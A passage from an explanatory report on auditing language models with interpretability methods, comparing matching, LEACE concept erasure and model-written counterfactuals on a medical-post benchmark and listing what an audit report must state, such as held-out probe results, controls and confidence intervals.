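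Each method's estimates received two scores. Error distance averages three measures of the difference between the estimated and reference effects, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes affects an outcome's probability more. Random guessing should score about 0.5. The table gives the results for medical posts.

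| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching, similarity of predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching, same predicted concepts | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

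The matching methods find the three most similar posts that have the new concept value and use the model's predictions for them. They need no access to the model's activations, yet every version did better than LEACE. The comparison isn't exact, because LEACE could be applied only to the three fine-tuned models, while the other scores also cover GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That difference probably doesn't explain LEACE's poor result, since the matching methods generally did better on the fine-tuned models with separate results.

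Toker and colleagues assume that erasing a concept with LEACE corresponds to the concept being absent. They therefore used LEACE only for medical posts, where a symptom can be absent. The assumption doesn't fit a change from one gender or occupation to another, because neither value means "no gender" or "no occupation".

Even for symptoms, though, LEACE sets the linear signal to its average, which lies between the values for present and absent. Suppose a model responds linearly to a symptom, and the symptom's presence raises the model's predicted probability of a disease by 40 points. If 80% of patients have the symptom, erasing it lowers the probability by only 8 points for a patient who has it. For a second symptom that adds 20 points and occurs in 30% of patients, erasure lowers the probability by 14 points. Both estimates are too small, and they wrongly rank the second symptom above the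 first.

Two other features of the benchmark may have contributed to the low score. The disease causes all the symptoms, so the symptoms are correlated, and erasing one removes information about the others. The researchers also had only about 500 posts to fit each explanation method, fewer than the 768 entries in an activation of DeBERTa, one of the fine-tuned models.

LEACE did better at finding the most important symptoms overall. For DeBERTa, two of the three symptoms it ranked highest were among the three with the largest true effects. An auditor might therefore use erasure to find concepts worth testing, but shouldn't report the size of the drop as the effect of changing a concept. LIBERTy didn't test directional patching, which sets a concept to a specific value and so comes closer to the change the benchmark measures.

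### What a report must state

A reader can check an audit of this kind only if the report contains the following information:

- **How the researchers made the labels and pairs.** The report should give the number of examples, their source, and everything besides the concept that differs between the groups. It should also show how often the behaviour occurs in each group, since a difference in refusal rates, for instance, can put refusal into the concept direction.
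- **Probe results on held-out data.** For an erasure, the report should give the accuracy of a newly trained probe before and after the edit, on data that contains every class and the prompt formats of the behavioural test. It should also name the token positions the probe reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probe for Nemotron3-49B was near chance in most layers when it read only the last token, so the study also averages its score over all tokens.
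- **The effect of whole-state patching at the same site.** In a hiring audit, this means copying the entire activation between two versions of a résumé. The result shows how much of the dependence on race passes through the site, and reveals whether a learned direction has a larger effect than the network's own difference.
- **Controls matched to the edit.** The report should compare the main edit with edits of the same size, including the erasure of an unrelated concept, and state how much each one changes the activation. It should count failed responses separately for every condition.
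- **Every site the researchers tried.** *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, from six datasets and 80 layers, and the rule for choosing among them. If 480 tests had no real effect to find, about 24 would still be significant at the 5% level. The report should therefore choose the site on one set of data and measure the effect on another.
- **Uncertainty in the final estimate.** A result of 9 in 50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 31%, so the report should give counts as well as percentages. The interval must reflect the independent units, such as patients or résumés, because ten recordings of one patient tell the reader less than recordings of ten patients.
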